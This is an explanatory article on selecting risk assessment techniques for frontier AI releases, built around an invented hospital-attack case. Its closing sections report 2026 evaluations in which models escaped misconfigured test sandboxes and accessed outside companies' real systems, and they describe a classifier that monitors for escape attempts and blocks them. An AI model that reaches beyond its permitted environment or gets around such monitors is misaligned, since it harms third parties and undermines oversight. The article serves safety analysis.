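# How frontier AI developers can choose a diverse set of risk assessment techniques

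## What a risk assessment technique is, and why developers must choose

Risk assessment means finding out what could cause harm, how likely and how serious that harm is, and whether an organisation can accept the risk. Banks, airlines, nuclear operators and biological laboratories have long done this and have developed many procedures for it. Frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, now have to assess the risks of products with a short history and a very wide range of uses.

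A risk assessment technique is a repeatable procedure for answering one or more of the questions in a risk assessment. In a fault tree, for example, engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the failures that could combine to cause it. In a Delphi survey, experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, found more than 100 techniques when they searched a leading standard and the practice of four industries. They advise AI companies to avoid relying on a single technique, so companies still have to choose which ones to use.

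### Basic terms

Suppose a frontier developer has finished training a model and must decide whether to release it. Some of its staff suspect the model might substantially help someone attack a hospital's computers.

Most of the vocabulary for discussing this case comes from ISO 31000, the *Risk management* guideline that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2018. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, so the chance that the new model outsells its forecast is also a risk. Safety standards use a narrower meaning, in which risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to the safety meaning, because the main concern with frontier AI is to protect people. The hospital case also needs that meaning,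 since the developer wants to know how likely patients are to be harmed, and how badly.

A hazard is a source or state that could lead to harm. Here the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in hospital software is a hazard, and it may exist for years without hurting anyone. Harm requires an event, such as an attacker using the model to enter the network and lock the patient records. The consequences are that surgeons postpone operations and ambulances drive to hospitals further away. Likelihood is the chance of something happening, which assessors may express in words or numbers.

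A safeguard is a measure that makes a harmful event less likely or less severe; risk standards call it a control. The developer could train the model to refuse requests for attack code, filter its outputs, or watch accounts for suspicious patterns of use. The hospital's offline backups are also a safeguard, although the developer has no say over them. ISO notes in its definition of a control that controls do not always have the effect people intend or assume. Safety engineers therefore distinguish inherent risk, the level before safeguards, from residual risk, the level with safeguards in place. The developer needs to estimate the residual risk to make a release decision, so it needs evidence about the safeguards as well as the model.

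### Identifying, analysing and evaluating risk

ISO divides risk assessment into three steps. In risk identification, staff find and describe the hazards, the events that could follow and the possible consequences. For the hospital, they might list an attacker who uses the model to write convincing emails to nurses, and another who uses it to find a server that nobody has updated. In risk analysis, they work out how each event could happen, how likely and severe it is, and how much safeguards change that. In risk evaluation, they compare the results with criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether the risk needs treatment. The developer can then release the model, delay it, restrict it to vetted customers or add safeguards.

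In practice, teams repeat these steps, and *Risk management* (IEC 31010, 2019), the International Electrotechnical Commission's companion standard on techniques, describes the process as iterative. For example, testers who attack a filter during risk analysis may find a way of misusing the model that nobody had listed, and the team then has to return to risk identification.

A single technique can also cover more than one step. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers split a system into its elements and record how each could fail, why, with what effect, and which safeguards already exist. This contributes to both identification and analysis. Developers choosing techniques will therefore find a technique's step less useful than its function, meaning the question it is used to answer: what could go wrong, why, how likely it is, how well safeguards work, or whether the risk is acceptable.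 "Risk analysis" alone covers several of these questions, so the IEC 31010 catalogue has separate groups for causes, for controls, and for consequences and likelihood.

### Techniques, processes, frameworks and safety cases

People often discuss techniques together with three other things that a developer may have.

ISO 31000 sets out a risk management process in which an organisation establishes the scope and criteria, assesses the risk, treats it, and monitors, records and reports along the way. A developer following this process would still need a risk assessment technique to estimate how many attackers would succeed with its model's help.

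A company's safety framework is a policy that sets out which dangers the company watches for, which findings trigger stronger safeguards and who decides. In the hospital case, the framework might forbid release without extra safeguards if the model gives substantial help with attacks on critical services. To find out whether the help is substantial, developers mostly use model evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many companies' frameworks concentrate on capabilities and tendencies, and deal less systematically with how a company deploys a model, including who gets access, which tools the model can operate and what other software it connects to. Such a framework may narrow the choice of techniques before anyone has considered it, because staff who only have to check a capability threshold have little reason to run anything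 except capability tests.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Its main claim depends on smaller claims, each supported by evidence, much of it from risk assessment techniques. For example, a developer might claim that the output filter stops nearly all requests for help with intrusions, and support this with the results of an attack on the filter. If the team never considered that the model could be stolen, the argument is incomplete even if the filter performs well, because a thief could run the model without the filter.

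### Where techniques come from

A developer can draw on general techniques from other industries, such as fault trees, scenario workshops and expert surveys, which help people organise what they know about a system and judge what might happen. It can also use tests made for AI. In a capability test, staff give the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and measure how many it completes. In red teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to get harmful output from the model or bypass its safeguards. In an uplift study, one group of people attempts a task with the model and a comparison group attempts it without the model.

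Koessler and Schuett left tests made for AI out of their review, but they say that general techniques will not be enough and that companies should also run evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Those evaluations are not enough on their own either because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, capability tests measure what a model can do and do not directly measure the risk it poses. A model that completes most of the tasks on a practice network could add very little risk if the attackers who target hospitals already have equally good tools, or a lot if many people want to attack hospitals and lack only the skill. The test score would be the same in both cases, so the developer needs another source of information about attackers and hospitals.

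### Three questions about one release

To answer "What could go wrong?", a team needs a technique that widens its view. One option is the structured what-if technique, in which a facilitator takes a group through prompts such as "timing" or "amount" to produce a list of possible events. Under "timing", the group might ask what happens if an attack comes on a holiday, when few technicians are on duty. Under "amount", they might ask what happens if the attacker breaks the job into forty small requests, each of which looks innocent. Capability tests are a poor substitute here because somebody has to choose the tasks before the test begins, and they won't include a danger that nobody thought of.

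"How likely is it?" calls for estimates, and usually for several kinds of estimate at once. Take some invented figures. Each year *N* = 200 people attempt a serious attack on a hospital. Without the model each has a probability *p*₀ = 0.02 of success; with its help the probability rises to *p*₁ = 0.05. The safeguards deny help to a share *b* of these people, who then attack without it. The number of successful attacks that the model adds each year is

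*N* × (1 − *b*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

| Share of attackers whom the safeguards stop from getting help | Successful attacks a year | Attacks added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 0.6 |

No single technique yields all of these inputs. The developer would have to estimate *N* from records of past attacks and the judgement of security experts. A trial with human users is the most direct way to estimate the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₀, while a capability test gives only a rough indication of it. Ziosi and colleagues describe a recent framework for risk modelling that is broadly similar. Analysts select representative scenarios, break each into a sequence of events, set a baseline for a world without AI, use benchmark results and other indicators as stand-ins for quantities they cannot observe, and combine the parts into an overall estimate. Researchers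 have applied the framework to nine models of cybersecurity risk.

The question "Do our safeguards work?" concerns *b*. In the table, stopping nine in ten attackers instead of half makes a fivefold difference. The developer could begin with a bow tie analysis, a diagram with the harmful event in the middle, its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the safeguards drawn on the paths between them. The diagram would show any path that has no safeguard, but to learn how often a safeguard fails, the developer needs red teamers who try to defeat it. Evidence about how often safeguards fail is scarce. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers have only recently introduced many of the safeguards for frontier AI, and that some have no sustained record of use in real conditions.

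The calculation also depends on the list of events from the what-if session. It assumes that the number of attackers stays at 200 whether or not the model is released. If the release attracts people who would otherwise never have tried an attack, the formula's result will be too low, however carefully the developer measured *b*. The formula also leaves out severity, so it counts an attack that delays appointments for a morning the same as one that shuts an intensive care unit.

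### Why choosing is difficult

Developers must choose among techniques because releases have deadlines and few people have the right knowledge. Techniques also differ in how much time and effort they take. Koessler and Schuett describe the fishbone method, in which a group draws a diagram of an unwanted event and its causes, as simple and quick. System-theoretic process analysis, a detailed study of how a system's controls could fail to keep it safe, takes much longer to learn and apply. Realistic tests of AI models can be slower still. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they may need many qualified participants or a great deal of computing power, and in areas that touch on national security the tests can create security risks. In the hospital case, the what-if session, the user trial and the red teaming would all need the same few people who know how to break into a network.

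Koessler and Schuett suggest that companies weigh the cost of a technique against its value of information, roughly the chance that its result improves a decision and the size of that improvement. If a developer has already decided to give the model only to vetted customers, another capability test may change nothing, but testing how easily an impostor passes the vetting could change the plan. The type of uncertainty also matters. IEC distinguishes variability that no further research can reduce, as in the throw of a die, from uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. For example, a developer can learn a good deal from a trial about how much the model helps, but no study can predict which hospital a criminal will pick next March.

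Each technique also tends to miss certain classes of hazards. The fishbone method traces causes in one direction and handles feedback loops badly, such as competition that pushes several companies to release sooner. Checklists tend to leave out hazards their writers did not foresee. Capability tests can understate what a model can do when testers allow it fewer attempts, less computing power or weaker tools than later users will have.

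IEC considers its techniques most applicable where complexity is moderate and some information is available. For very novel issues with little experience behind them, such as those raised by frontier AI, it warns that conventional analysis may not be useful and adds that multiple techniques "might be used" to gain a partial understanding. Koessler and Schuett quote from the same passage but give firmer advice that companies should use several techniques in a given situation, even where the techniques overlap. Neither statement specifies which techniques a developer should pick. BSI, the British standards body, also notes that the standard's list is incomplete and makes no recommendation about how effective any technique is in given circumstances.

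The number of techniques is also a poor guide. IEC acknowledges that some techniques are based on similar concepts but have different names because they developed in different sectors. A developer that picks two of these may have chosen techniques with the same function and largely the same blind spots. The same name can also refer to different techniques. Koessler and Schuett note that AI companies use "red teaming" both for simulated attacks on the company's own security and for attempts to draw harmful output from a model. The first helps show whether a thief could steal the model that might be used against the hospital, and the second whether a customer could misuse it.

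A set of techniques is therefore diverse when the techniques differ in function or blind spots. Suppose one team runs five capability tests on practice networks, while another runs a what-if session, a small user trial and a red-teaming exercise against the output filter. The first team probably has a more precise measure of the model's skill at intrusion, but it has learned nothing about whether the filter withstands attack and has no estimate of how much the model helps a human attacker.

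## How IEC 31010 sorts techniques and guides the choice

A developer that wants techniques with different functions can start from IEC 31010, which sorts techniques by function, gives advice on choosing among them, and includes tables of what each one requires. The 2019 edition replaced one from 2009 and widened the range of techniques. ISO's announcement of the new edition, *Understanding risk with newly updated International Standard*, credits it to a joint working group of experts from IEC's committee on dependability and ISO's committee on risk management. Of the 46 ISO members that voted on it, 44 approved.

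### Status of the 2019 edition

The standard is guidance, so companies do not certify against it as they do against ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. IEC described the 2009 edition as "not intended for certification, regulatory or contractual use". The 2019 scope omits that sentence, but IEC still states in the foreword that its publications are recommendations and that it does not itself attest conformity. Regulators can give such guidance more force. For example, Malaysia adopted the standard word for word in 2021, and its national standards are voluntary unless a regulator makes them mandatory.

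IEC 31010 does not seem to be under revision. Its latest review closed on 3 September 2024, according to its catalogue entry, which does not give the outcome. The Japanese Standards Association's *ISO/TC 262（リスクマネジメント）規格開発動向* (2025), a December list of the risk management committee's projects, shows no revision stage for the standard. In November 2025, the dependability committee's techniques group was working on other documents, including the separate standards on fault trees and on failure modes and effects analysis (IEC, 2025). In September 2026, the American National Standards Institute still listed the 2019 edition as the most recent, with no amendments.

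ISO 31000 is being revised, and the revision was at the committee draft stage in December 2025, according to the Japanese Standards Association. The tables in IEC 31010 use the steps of ISO 31000, so they may need to change if the new edition alters those steps.

### Ten groups and 42 techniques

The catalogue is an annex with 42 entries in ten groups. IEC lists the entries in each group alphabetically, so their order does not indicate importance.

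| Purpose of the group | Entries | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting views | 5 | Brainstorming, Delphi, nominal group technique, interviews, surveys |
| Identifying risk | 5 | Checklists, failure modes and effects analysis, hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), scenario analysis, structured what-if technique |
| Finding causes and drivers | 2 | Cindynic approach, fishbone method |
| Analysing controls | 3 | Bow tie, hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), layers of protection analysis |
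| Understanding consequences and likelihood | 10 | Bayesian analysis, Bayesian networks, business impact analysis, cause-consequence analysis, event trees, fault trees, human reliability analysis, Markov analysis, Monte Carlo simulation, privacy impact analysis |
| Analysing dependencies | 2 | Causal mapping, cross impact analysis |
| Measuring risk | 3 | Toxicological risk assessment, value at risk, conditional value at risk |
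| Evaluating significance | 5 | "As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), frequency-number diagrams, Pareto charts, reliability centred maintenance, risk indices |
| Selecting between options | 4 | Cost/benefit analysis, decision trees, game theory, multi-criteria analysis |
| Recording and reporting | 3 | Risk registers, consequence/likelihood matrix, S-curves |

Techniques in the first group produce input for the other techniques. In the nominal group technique, for example, people write down ideas silently, discuss them, and then vote privately. The identification group includes HAZOP, in which a team examines each part of a planned process and asks how it could deviate from what the designer intended.

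Analysts use the cindynic approach to look for gaps in what each party knows and for disagreements between parties. In the hospital case, it might show that the developer assumes hospitals repair known weaknesses within days, while hospital technicians expect to need months. In layers of protection analysis, engineers work out how much a series of safeguards reduces a risk. An event tree starts from something that has gone wrong and follows what happens as each safeguard holds or fails. Cross impact analysis estimates how the probabilities of related events change once one of them has happened.

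Some entries are of little use to a frontier developer. Value at risk estimates losses on a financial portfolio, and toxicological assessment deals with exposure to harmful agents such as chemicals. The entries are also unevenly distributed, with ten for consequences and likelihood and only three for controls, even though the hospital calculation depended heavily on how well the safeguards work.

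IEC 31010 groups techniques by their primary application, so a developer who reads only one group will miss relevant techniques. For example, the group for causes contains two techniques, but not fault trees or causal mapping. Engineers use fault trees to analyse causes, but the standard lists them under likelihood, and it lists causal mapping under dependencies.

### What clause 7 asks the user to consider

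Clause 7 of IEC 31010 lists ten things to consider when selecting a technique: the purpose of the assessment, stakeholders' needs, legal and contractual requirements, the operating environment, the importance of the decision, any decision criteria and their form, the time available, the information available, the complexity of the situation, and the available expertise.

In the hospital case, the assessment informs a release decision, and a wrong decision could hurt patients. The framework states its limit in words, as "substantial" help, so somebody has to turn it into a number before a quantitative result can be compared with it. Time and expertise are limited. There is some information about past attacks on hospitals but almost none about attackers who have used this model.

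The choice between qualitative and quantitative techniques depends mainly on which form of output people can use and whether reliable data exist. IEC warns that quantitative techniques generally need good data, but says the rigour of applying them can improve understanding even when the result is uncertain. For instance, a developer that writes down the formula for added attacks will notice that it needs to estimate how many people the safeguards stop, even if its first estimate is a guess.

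### How the tables describe each technique

A table in the standard's first annex rates all 42 entries on eight characteristics. Four describe where a technique fits: its application, its scope (a whole organisation, a project or a single process), its time horizon and the level of decision it serves. The other four are the starting data it needs, the expertise, the form of the output and the effort. These are IEC's ratings for eight techniques that could matter in the hospital case:

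| Technique | Data needed | Expertise | Output | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured what-if technique | Medium | Low to moderate | Qualitative | Low to medium |
| Scenario analysis | Low to medium | Moderate | Qualitative | Low to medium |
| Delphi | None | Moderate | Qualitative | Medium |
| Bayesian analysis | Medium | High | Quantitative | Medium |
| Bow tie | Low | Low to moderate | Qualitative or semi-quantitative | Low |
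| Event tree | Low to medium | Moderate | Qualitative or quantitative | Medium |
| Multi-criteria analysis | Low | Moderate | Qualitative | Low to medium |
| ALARP | High | High | Qualitative or quantitative | High |

Only the expertise ratings are defined by roughly how much training a technique takes. Low means that the technique is intuitive or takes one or two days' training, moderate means a longer course, and high means significant training or specialist knowledge. IEC gives no hours, costs or sample sizes for the effort and data ratings, so those ratings are more useful for comparing techniques than for planning a budget.

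In another table, which covers the steps of ISO 31000, IEC rates each technique as strongly applicable, applicable or not applicable to risk identification, three parts of risk analysis (consequence, likelihood and level of risk) and risk evaluation. The table has 41 rows because it omits risk registers and conditional value at risk and splits failure modes and effects analysis into two versions. IEC rates 16 rows as strongly applicable to identification, 18 to consequence, 12 to likelihood, 6 to level of risk and 16 to evaluation.

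The second table has no column for causes or safeguards. A developer who wants a technique for assessing whether its safeguards work has to search the application column of the first table.

### A shortlist for the hospital case

Suppose the developer has six weeks and a few security experts. It sets aside every technique whose effort rating reaches "high", then works through its questions one at a time.

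For "What could go wrong?", the developer starts with the 16 techniques that IEC marks as strongly applicable to identification. The effort condition removes eight, including interviews, surveys and HAZOP. Only three of the remaining eight have identifying risk as a listed application: checklists, scenario analysis and the structured what-if technique. The developer drops checklists because writing a good one takes a lot of past experience, which nobody has with this model.

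Scenario analysis and the what-if technique have identical rows in the table of steps, so the developer has to read their descriptions to choose between them. In scenario analysis, a group works through a plausible future in detail, whereas the what-if prompts produce a broader list. The developer is worried about missing something, so it chooses the what-if technique. IEC reports that groups tend to produce fewer ideas than the same people working alone, partly because ideas converge and people wait their turn. Since the what-if technique is a form of structured brainstorming, the facilitator would do well to let participants write down their own answers first.

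IEC 31010 rates 12 techniques as strongly applicable to the question "How likely is it?" Of these, Bayesian analysis, decision trees, Markov analysis and risk indices meet the effort condition. Risk indices do not give a fully quantitative result, decision trees are for comparing options, and IEC rates Markov analysis as suited to single processes or equipment. That leaves Bayesian analysis, which IEC describes as a way to combine data with subjective information.

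A simplified version, again with invented figures, shows the effect. The experts put an attacker's chance of success with the model's help at 0.05, and the analysts give that judgement the weight of 40 attempts with two successes. In a user trial, 6 of 60 participants succeed. Combined, these give 8 successes in 100 attempts, so the estimate rises to 0.08. If the safeguards stop 90% of attackers from getting help, the estimate of successful attacks the model adds each year rises from 0.6 to 200 × 0.1 × (0.08 − 0.02) = 1.2. If the analysts had trusted the experts less and given their judgement the weight of 20 attempts with one success, the estimated chance of success would have risen to 7 in 80, or nearly 0.09.

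The developer still needs to estimate the number of attackers, partly from expert judgement. A Delphi survey is an obvious way to do this, but IEC's table marks Delphi as not applicable to likelihood, even though the same standard describes using it to gain consensus on the likelihood of future events. A developer that used the table as a strict filter would therefore lose a technique it needs. The effort condition similarly excludes Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs, because the technique's effort rating covers everything from small models to very large ones. However, an analyst could probably simulate the four-input hospital formula in an afternoon.

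To answer "Do our safeguards work?", the developer uses the application column, which lists five techniques that analyse controls. It keeps the bow tie and the event tree. It rules out layers of protection analysis, which can take high effort; business impact analysis, which concerns disruption to an organisation's own operations; and HACCP, which came from food safety and is mainly a scheme for monitoring controls along a process.

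The event tree quantifies the paths that the bow tie shows. Suppose that training the model to refuse fails against 40% of attackers and the output filter fails against 25%. If the two fail independently, both fail against 10%, the safeguards stop 90%, and with the original success rates the model adds 0.6 attacks a year. But the same disguised request may get past both. If everyone who beats the filter also beats the refusal training, both fail against 25% and the model adds 1.5 attacks a year. IEC tells analysts to check whether controls function independently and whether a common cause could defeat several of them. The tree doesn't show this, so the developer has to find out by having red teamers attack both safeguards together.

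The effort condition does the most harm in risk evaluation, when the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. It leaves seven of the sixteen techniques that are strongly applicable to evaluation, among them Pareto charts, privacy impact analysis and value at risk. It excludes ALARP and frequency-number diagrams, the two that most directly address whether a risk to people is tolerable. Under ALARP, the developer would ask whether reducing the risk further is reasonably practicable. A frequency-number diagram plots how often accidents happen against how many people they kill.

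Multi-criteria analysis meets the developer's condition and could help it compare full release, delay and release to vetted customers without putting a price on each outcome. But it only ranks the options, and the best of the three may still be too dangerous. IEC advises users in clause 7 to match the number and type of techniques to the significance of the decision. The developer therefore has good reason to relax its condition for this decision and carry out an ALARP analysis.

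### How firmly IEC recommends several techniques

IEC 31010 is more cautious than Koessler and Schuett about using several techniques. Clause 7 states that "applying more than one technique can sometimes provide useful additional understanding". Under the drafting rules that IEC and ISO share, "should" marks a recommendation and "can" only a possibility. IEC does use "should" when it advises users to scale the number of techniques to the decision, but in the same sentence it tells them to consider limited time, other resources and opportunity costs. The standard therefore supports using more techniques for an important release, but has no general rule that every assessment needs several.

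IEC 31010 also gives more than one reason for combining techniques. One is to validate a result. This calls for techniques with the same function, so that analysts can compare their answers. In the hospital case, analysts could check the formula against incident records from a period when attackers already had a comparable model. Agreement between the two estimates would be weak evidence for either if both relied on the same expert's guess about the number of attackers.

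Techniques can also handle different parts of the same assessment. IEC 31010 refers to a technical report on using event trees, fault trees and Markov analysis together to assess complex systems. A quick technique can also prepare for a slower one. IEC 31010 describes the structured what-if technique as a first stage that makes HAZOP or failure modes and effects analysis more efficient.

IEC 31010 gives the remaining reason for using several techniques in clause 5. When an issue is very novel or stakeholders disagree strongly, several techniques together may yield a partial understanding, which people then weigh in light of their values and stakeholders' views. In familiar situations, people can follow established procedures.

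Different parts of the hospital case fall at different points on this range. Criminals attacked hospitals before the model existed, and testers can try the output filter a thousand times in a week, so conventional analysis should work reasonably well on those parts. Nobody has comparable experience of how many new people would attempt an attack because the model was available. For that part, the developer would have to combine interviews, scenarios and expert estimates, and admit that the answer is partial.

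### What the standard leaves to the developer

The standard contains no assessment of how effective its techniques are, so a technique's inclusion in the catalogue is not an endorsement. For example, IEC advises against doing arithmetic on ordinal scales, where the numbers show only an order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but it need not be twice as bad. Yet the catalogue includes risk indices. In IEC's description, assessors using these score factors on ordinal scales and, in the simplest versions, multiply and divide the scores. Koessler and Schuett went further than the standard when they selected ten techniques for AI companies, since this required judging which techniques are worth using.

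IEC 31010 does not measure how much any two techniques overlap, and its tables can mislead a developer who tries to infer this. Checklists, interviews, surveys, Delphi and the cindynic approach have identical rows in the table of steps, although a checklist depends on past experience and the cindynic approach looks for disagreements. The structured what-if technique has a different row from HAZOP, although IEC calls it a simpler form of HAZOP. In the table of characteristics, HACCP and layers of protection analysis have the same description, word for word. The description fits only layers of protection analysis, so this is probably an editing error.

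Two further gaps matter especially for frontier AI. Most of the techniques assume that people can identify the risks or their sources, so they offer little protection against a danger nobody has thought of. IEC also leaves out techniques for extreme values, meaning rare and very severe outcomes. It warns that an average hides such outcomes, and that multiplying likelihood by consequence makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. A developer worried about an attack that shuts every hospital in a region would have to look elsewhere for methods to estimate that risk.

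The catalogue has no tests made for AI models, such as capability tests, uplift studies or red teaming. In the hospital example, the numbers from trials and from attacks on the filter therefore came from outside the standard. Separate ISO and IEC guidance on AI, ISO/IEC 23894, *Guidance on risk management* (2023), adapts the ISO 31000 process to organisations that develop or use AI. Its annexes cover objectives, sources of risk and the life cycle of an AI system. A developer could use its list of risk sources as prompts for the what-if session, but would still need IEC 31010 or a similar catalogue for the techniques themselves.

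## How one review reduced a hundred techniques to ten

Koessler and Schuett chose their ten techniques specifically to assess catastrophic risks from AI, by which they loosely mean harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order. A developer reading their list today needs to know their reasons, because some depended on how AI companies worked in 2023 and others apply only to catastrophes.

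### From the search to the shortlist

Koessler and Schuett started with IEC 31010 and then searched four industries with a long tradition of risk assessment: finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They read textbooks and guidelines from international agencies, and consulted risk management experts. They found more than 100 techniques, but IEC 31010 already contained most of the popular ones. The wider search changed the result very little, since system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the only one of the ten chosen techniques that they describe as missing from the standard.

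The review excluded techniques on four grounds. It left out techniques that apply only to a company's own losses and not to harm to society, and those that neglect very unlikely but extremely harmful events. It also left out techniques for making people perform routine tasks reliably, because it identified no routine task at AI companies that could lead to catastrophe if done badly. Finally, it excluded many techniques developed for hardware, on the assumption that hardware failures matter much less for catastrophic risks from AI.

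An appendix gives their reasons for leaving out 35 popular techniques. The four grounds account for 15 of these:

| Ground for exclusion | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Covers only business losses | Business impact analysis, value at risk, conditional value at risk |
| Neglects rare, extreme events | Monte Carlo simulation, value at risk, S-curves |
| Suits routine human tasks | Job hazard analysis, human reliability analysis |
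| Comes from hardware reliability | Failure modes and effects analysis, HAZOP, event trees, fault trees, cause-consequence analysis, master logic diagrams, layers of protection analysis, reliability centred maintenance |

Most of the other 20 resemble or form part of a technique that Koessler and Schuett kept. The shortlist and the appendix together cover 45 entries, so readers cannot check why Koessler and Schuett excluded more than half of the techniques from the search.

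Among the remaining techniques, Koessler and Schuett gave priority to those that can deal with interactions between events, combine the views of people with different knowledge, and clarify future developments. They also preferred qualitative techniques to quantitative ones, since no AI catastrophe has happened and the likelihood of one is very hard to estimate. They still included some quantitative techniques because they thought companies should try to use numbers, which make concerns more concrete and easier to compare. They aimed for variety too, so when several techniques were very similar, they kept one as a representative.

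This left three techniques for identifying risks (scenario analysis, the fishbone method, and risk typologies and taxonomies), five for analysing them (causal mapping, Delphi, cross-impact analysis, bow tie analysis and STPA) and two for evaluating them (checklists and risk matrices).

### How much the priorities explain

The priorities explain about half of the list. Koessler and Schuett credit causal mapping and cross-impact analysis with handling interactions, combining viewpoints and looking ahead. They credit Delphi with combining viewpoints and looking ahead, and scenario analysis with looking ahead. They added STPA because it can examine complex interactions. They chose the other five for different reasons. For example, they chose the fishbone method partly because it is simple, bow tie analysis because it focuses on safeguards, and checklists because they let staff across a company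 help evaluate risks.

The number of priorities a technique meets is also a poor guide to how strongly Koessler and Schuett recommend it. Cross-impact analysis meets more priorities than almost any other technique, but they give it the weakest of three grades, "encouraged", probably because it is complicated and can take months. They give risk matrices the strongest grade, and the only reason they state is that matrices let people compare and prioritise risks.

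The aim of variety therefore seems to explain much of the selection. Neither of the two techniques for evaluating risks is credited with meeting any of the priorities, so a list based on the priorities alone might have contained nothing to help a company decide whether a risk is acceptable. A developer that scores techniques one at a time and takes the top ten could end up with the same gap.

Koessler and Schuett give no measure of similarity, no rule for deciding which of two similar techniques to keep, and no scores or weights for the other criteria. Other reviewers could therefore apply the same criteria carefully and choose a different ten.

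### Business losses and rare events

The requirement that a technique apply to society is reasonable, but Koessler and Schuett apply it to where a technique is normally used, and this can exclude one that would work elsewhere. Take an invented example in which a developer considers 100 equally likely years. In 95 of them no hospital shuts because of the model, in four years ten hospitals shut, and in one year 200 shut. The average is 2.4 hospitals a year. Value at risk at the 95% level is the loss that at least 95% of years do not exceed, which here is zero. Conditional value at risk at the same level is the average over the worst 5% of years:

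(4 × 10 + 1 × 200) / 5 = 48 hospitals.

Value at risk misses the disaster, which supports excluding it for neglecting extremes. Conditional value at risk focuses on the extremes, and its arithmetic also works for losses that aren't financial. Koessler and Schuett exclude it only because they consider it limited to financial risks. A better objection would be that it needs a probability for each outcome, including the year in which 200 hospitals shut, and nobody has good evidence for that probability.

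Koessler and Schuett are less consistent about Monte Carlo simulation. They exclude it because it neglects low-probability risks, and add that cross-impact analysis already includes it. Analysts using cross-impact analysis usually run Monte Carlo simulations to check that the experts' estimates are consistent, and Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that these simulations focus on the most likely scenarios and may neglect extreme outcomes. If neglecting rare events were a strict ground for exclusion, they would have to exclude cross-impact analysis too.

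Part of the problem with Monte Carlo simulation is how people use it. If an event has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in each run, the chance that it never appears in *n* runs is

(1 − 0.0001)^*n*.

With 1,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that the analyst never sees the event. With 100,000 runs it should appear about ten times, but readers still won't see it in a report that shows only the average or the most common outcomes. More runs don't help if nobody put the event into the model, and cross-impact analysis has the same limitation.

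Keeping cross-impact analysis was still defensible, because few of the other techniques show how one event changes the likelihood of another. Developers that use it for catastrophic risks should examine the unlikely scenarios it generates as well as the likely ones. They should also treat its neglect of rare events as a weakness that another technique can offset. Koessler and Schuett treat it that way in this case, despite their stated rule.

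### Techniques from hardware engineering

The origin of hardware techniques is a weak reason to object to them, though it is one of two that Koessler and Schuett give. They themselves say that most of these techniques can be applied to other problems. They also recommend Delphi, which came from military research, and the fishbone method, which came from quality control in manufacturing.

Their stronger objection is that fault trees and event trees represent risks only as events that either happen or don't, linked in straight causal chains. Catastrophic risks from AI would also involve economic and political factors that influence one another, such as competition to release models sooner.

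But the same objection applies to two techniques they kept. Koessler and Schuett say that the fishbone method can be seen as a special type of fault tree analysis, and that bow tie analysis can be understood as involving both fault and event trees. They argue that the fishbone method adds categories of causes to prompt people, and that bow tie analysis adds a focus on safeguards and the work of maintaining them. They also call the simplicity of both techniques a major limitation. A developer can draw either diagram quickly. To build a fault tree, it must state which failures have to occur together, but it can then use the tree to calculate a probability, so a developer that needs this calculation has reason to use a fault tree.

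Koessler and Schuett named three developments that should lead companies to reconsider hardware techniques: safety mechanisms built into hardware, the use of one AI system to control another that is dangerous, and AI becoming part of critical infrastructure. At least one has now happened. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a classifier that monitors models during tests. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Because the classifier is a component with a definite job, engineers can ask how it might fail, how often, and what else would have to fail at the same time. Fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis are designed for these questions, though they are of little use for analyzing competition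 between companies.

### Routine work and the misconfigured tests of 2026

The exclusion of techniques for routine human tasks has held up least well. Koessler and Schuett said that companies should reconsider these techniques if employees began overseeing a dangerous AI system or its use. They were also doubtful about job hazard analysis, in which people break a task into its smallest steps and ask what could go wrong at each one. For model evaluations, they thought it would be extremely comprehensive and might not add much, because safety was already the top priority in designing such tests.

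In July and August 2026, three developers disclosed tests in which that assumption had failed. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had reached the internet and then the real systems of outside organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The tests took place in an environment run by Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The earliest cases dated from April, and neither company had noticed them.

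The open connection was one of several errors in the setup. The instructions told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, so it had reason to treat any system it found as part of the exercise. They also didn't limit where it could look for the hidden information it had to retrieve. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Nobody had checked every path to the internet before the tests began.

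Meta had a similar case. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which called it "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also disclosed a case in an Irregular test, where internet access was open by mistake and a fictional target again shared its name with a real website.

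A job hazard analysis of such a test would go through the steps in the table below. The last column shows what Anthropic now asks of organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards.

| Step | What went wrong in Anthropic's tests | What Anthropic now requests |
|---|---|---|
| Configure the network | The machines had a live internet connection | Verify the configuration before every evaluation |
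| Choose a target | A fictional company shared its name with a real website | List the permitted targets in the instructions |
| Write the instructions | They claimed there was no internet access and set no limits on the search | State limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet" |
| Check that the exercise works | In some runs the model could not reach its intended target | Confirm that the task can be solved |
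| Run the test | Nobody noticed the open connection while the tests were running | Monitor continuously and stop any run that goes out of scope |

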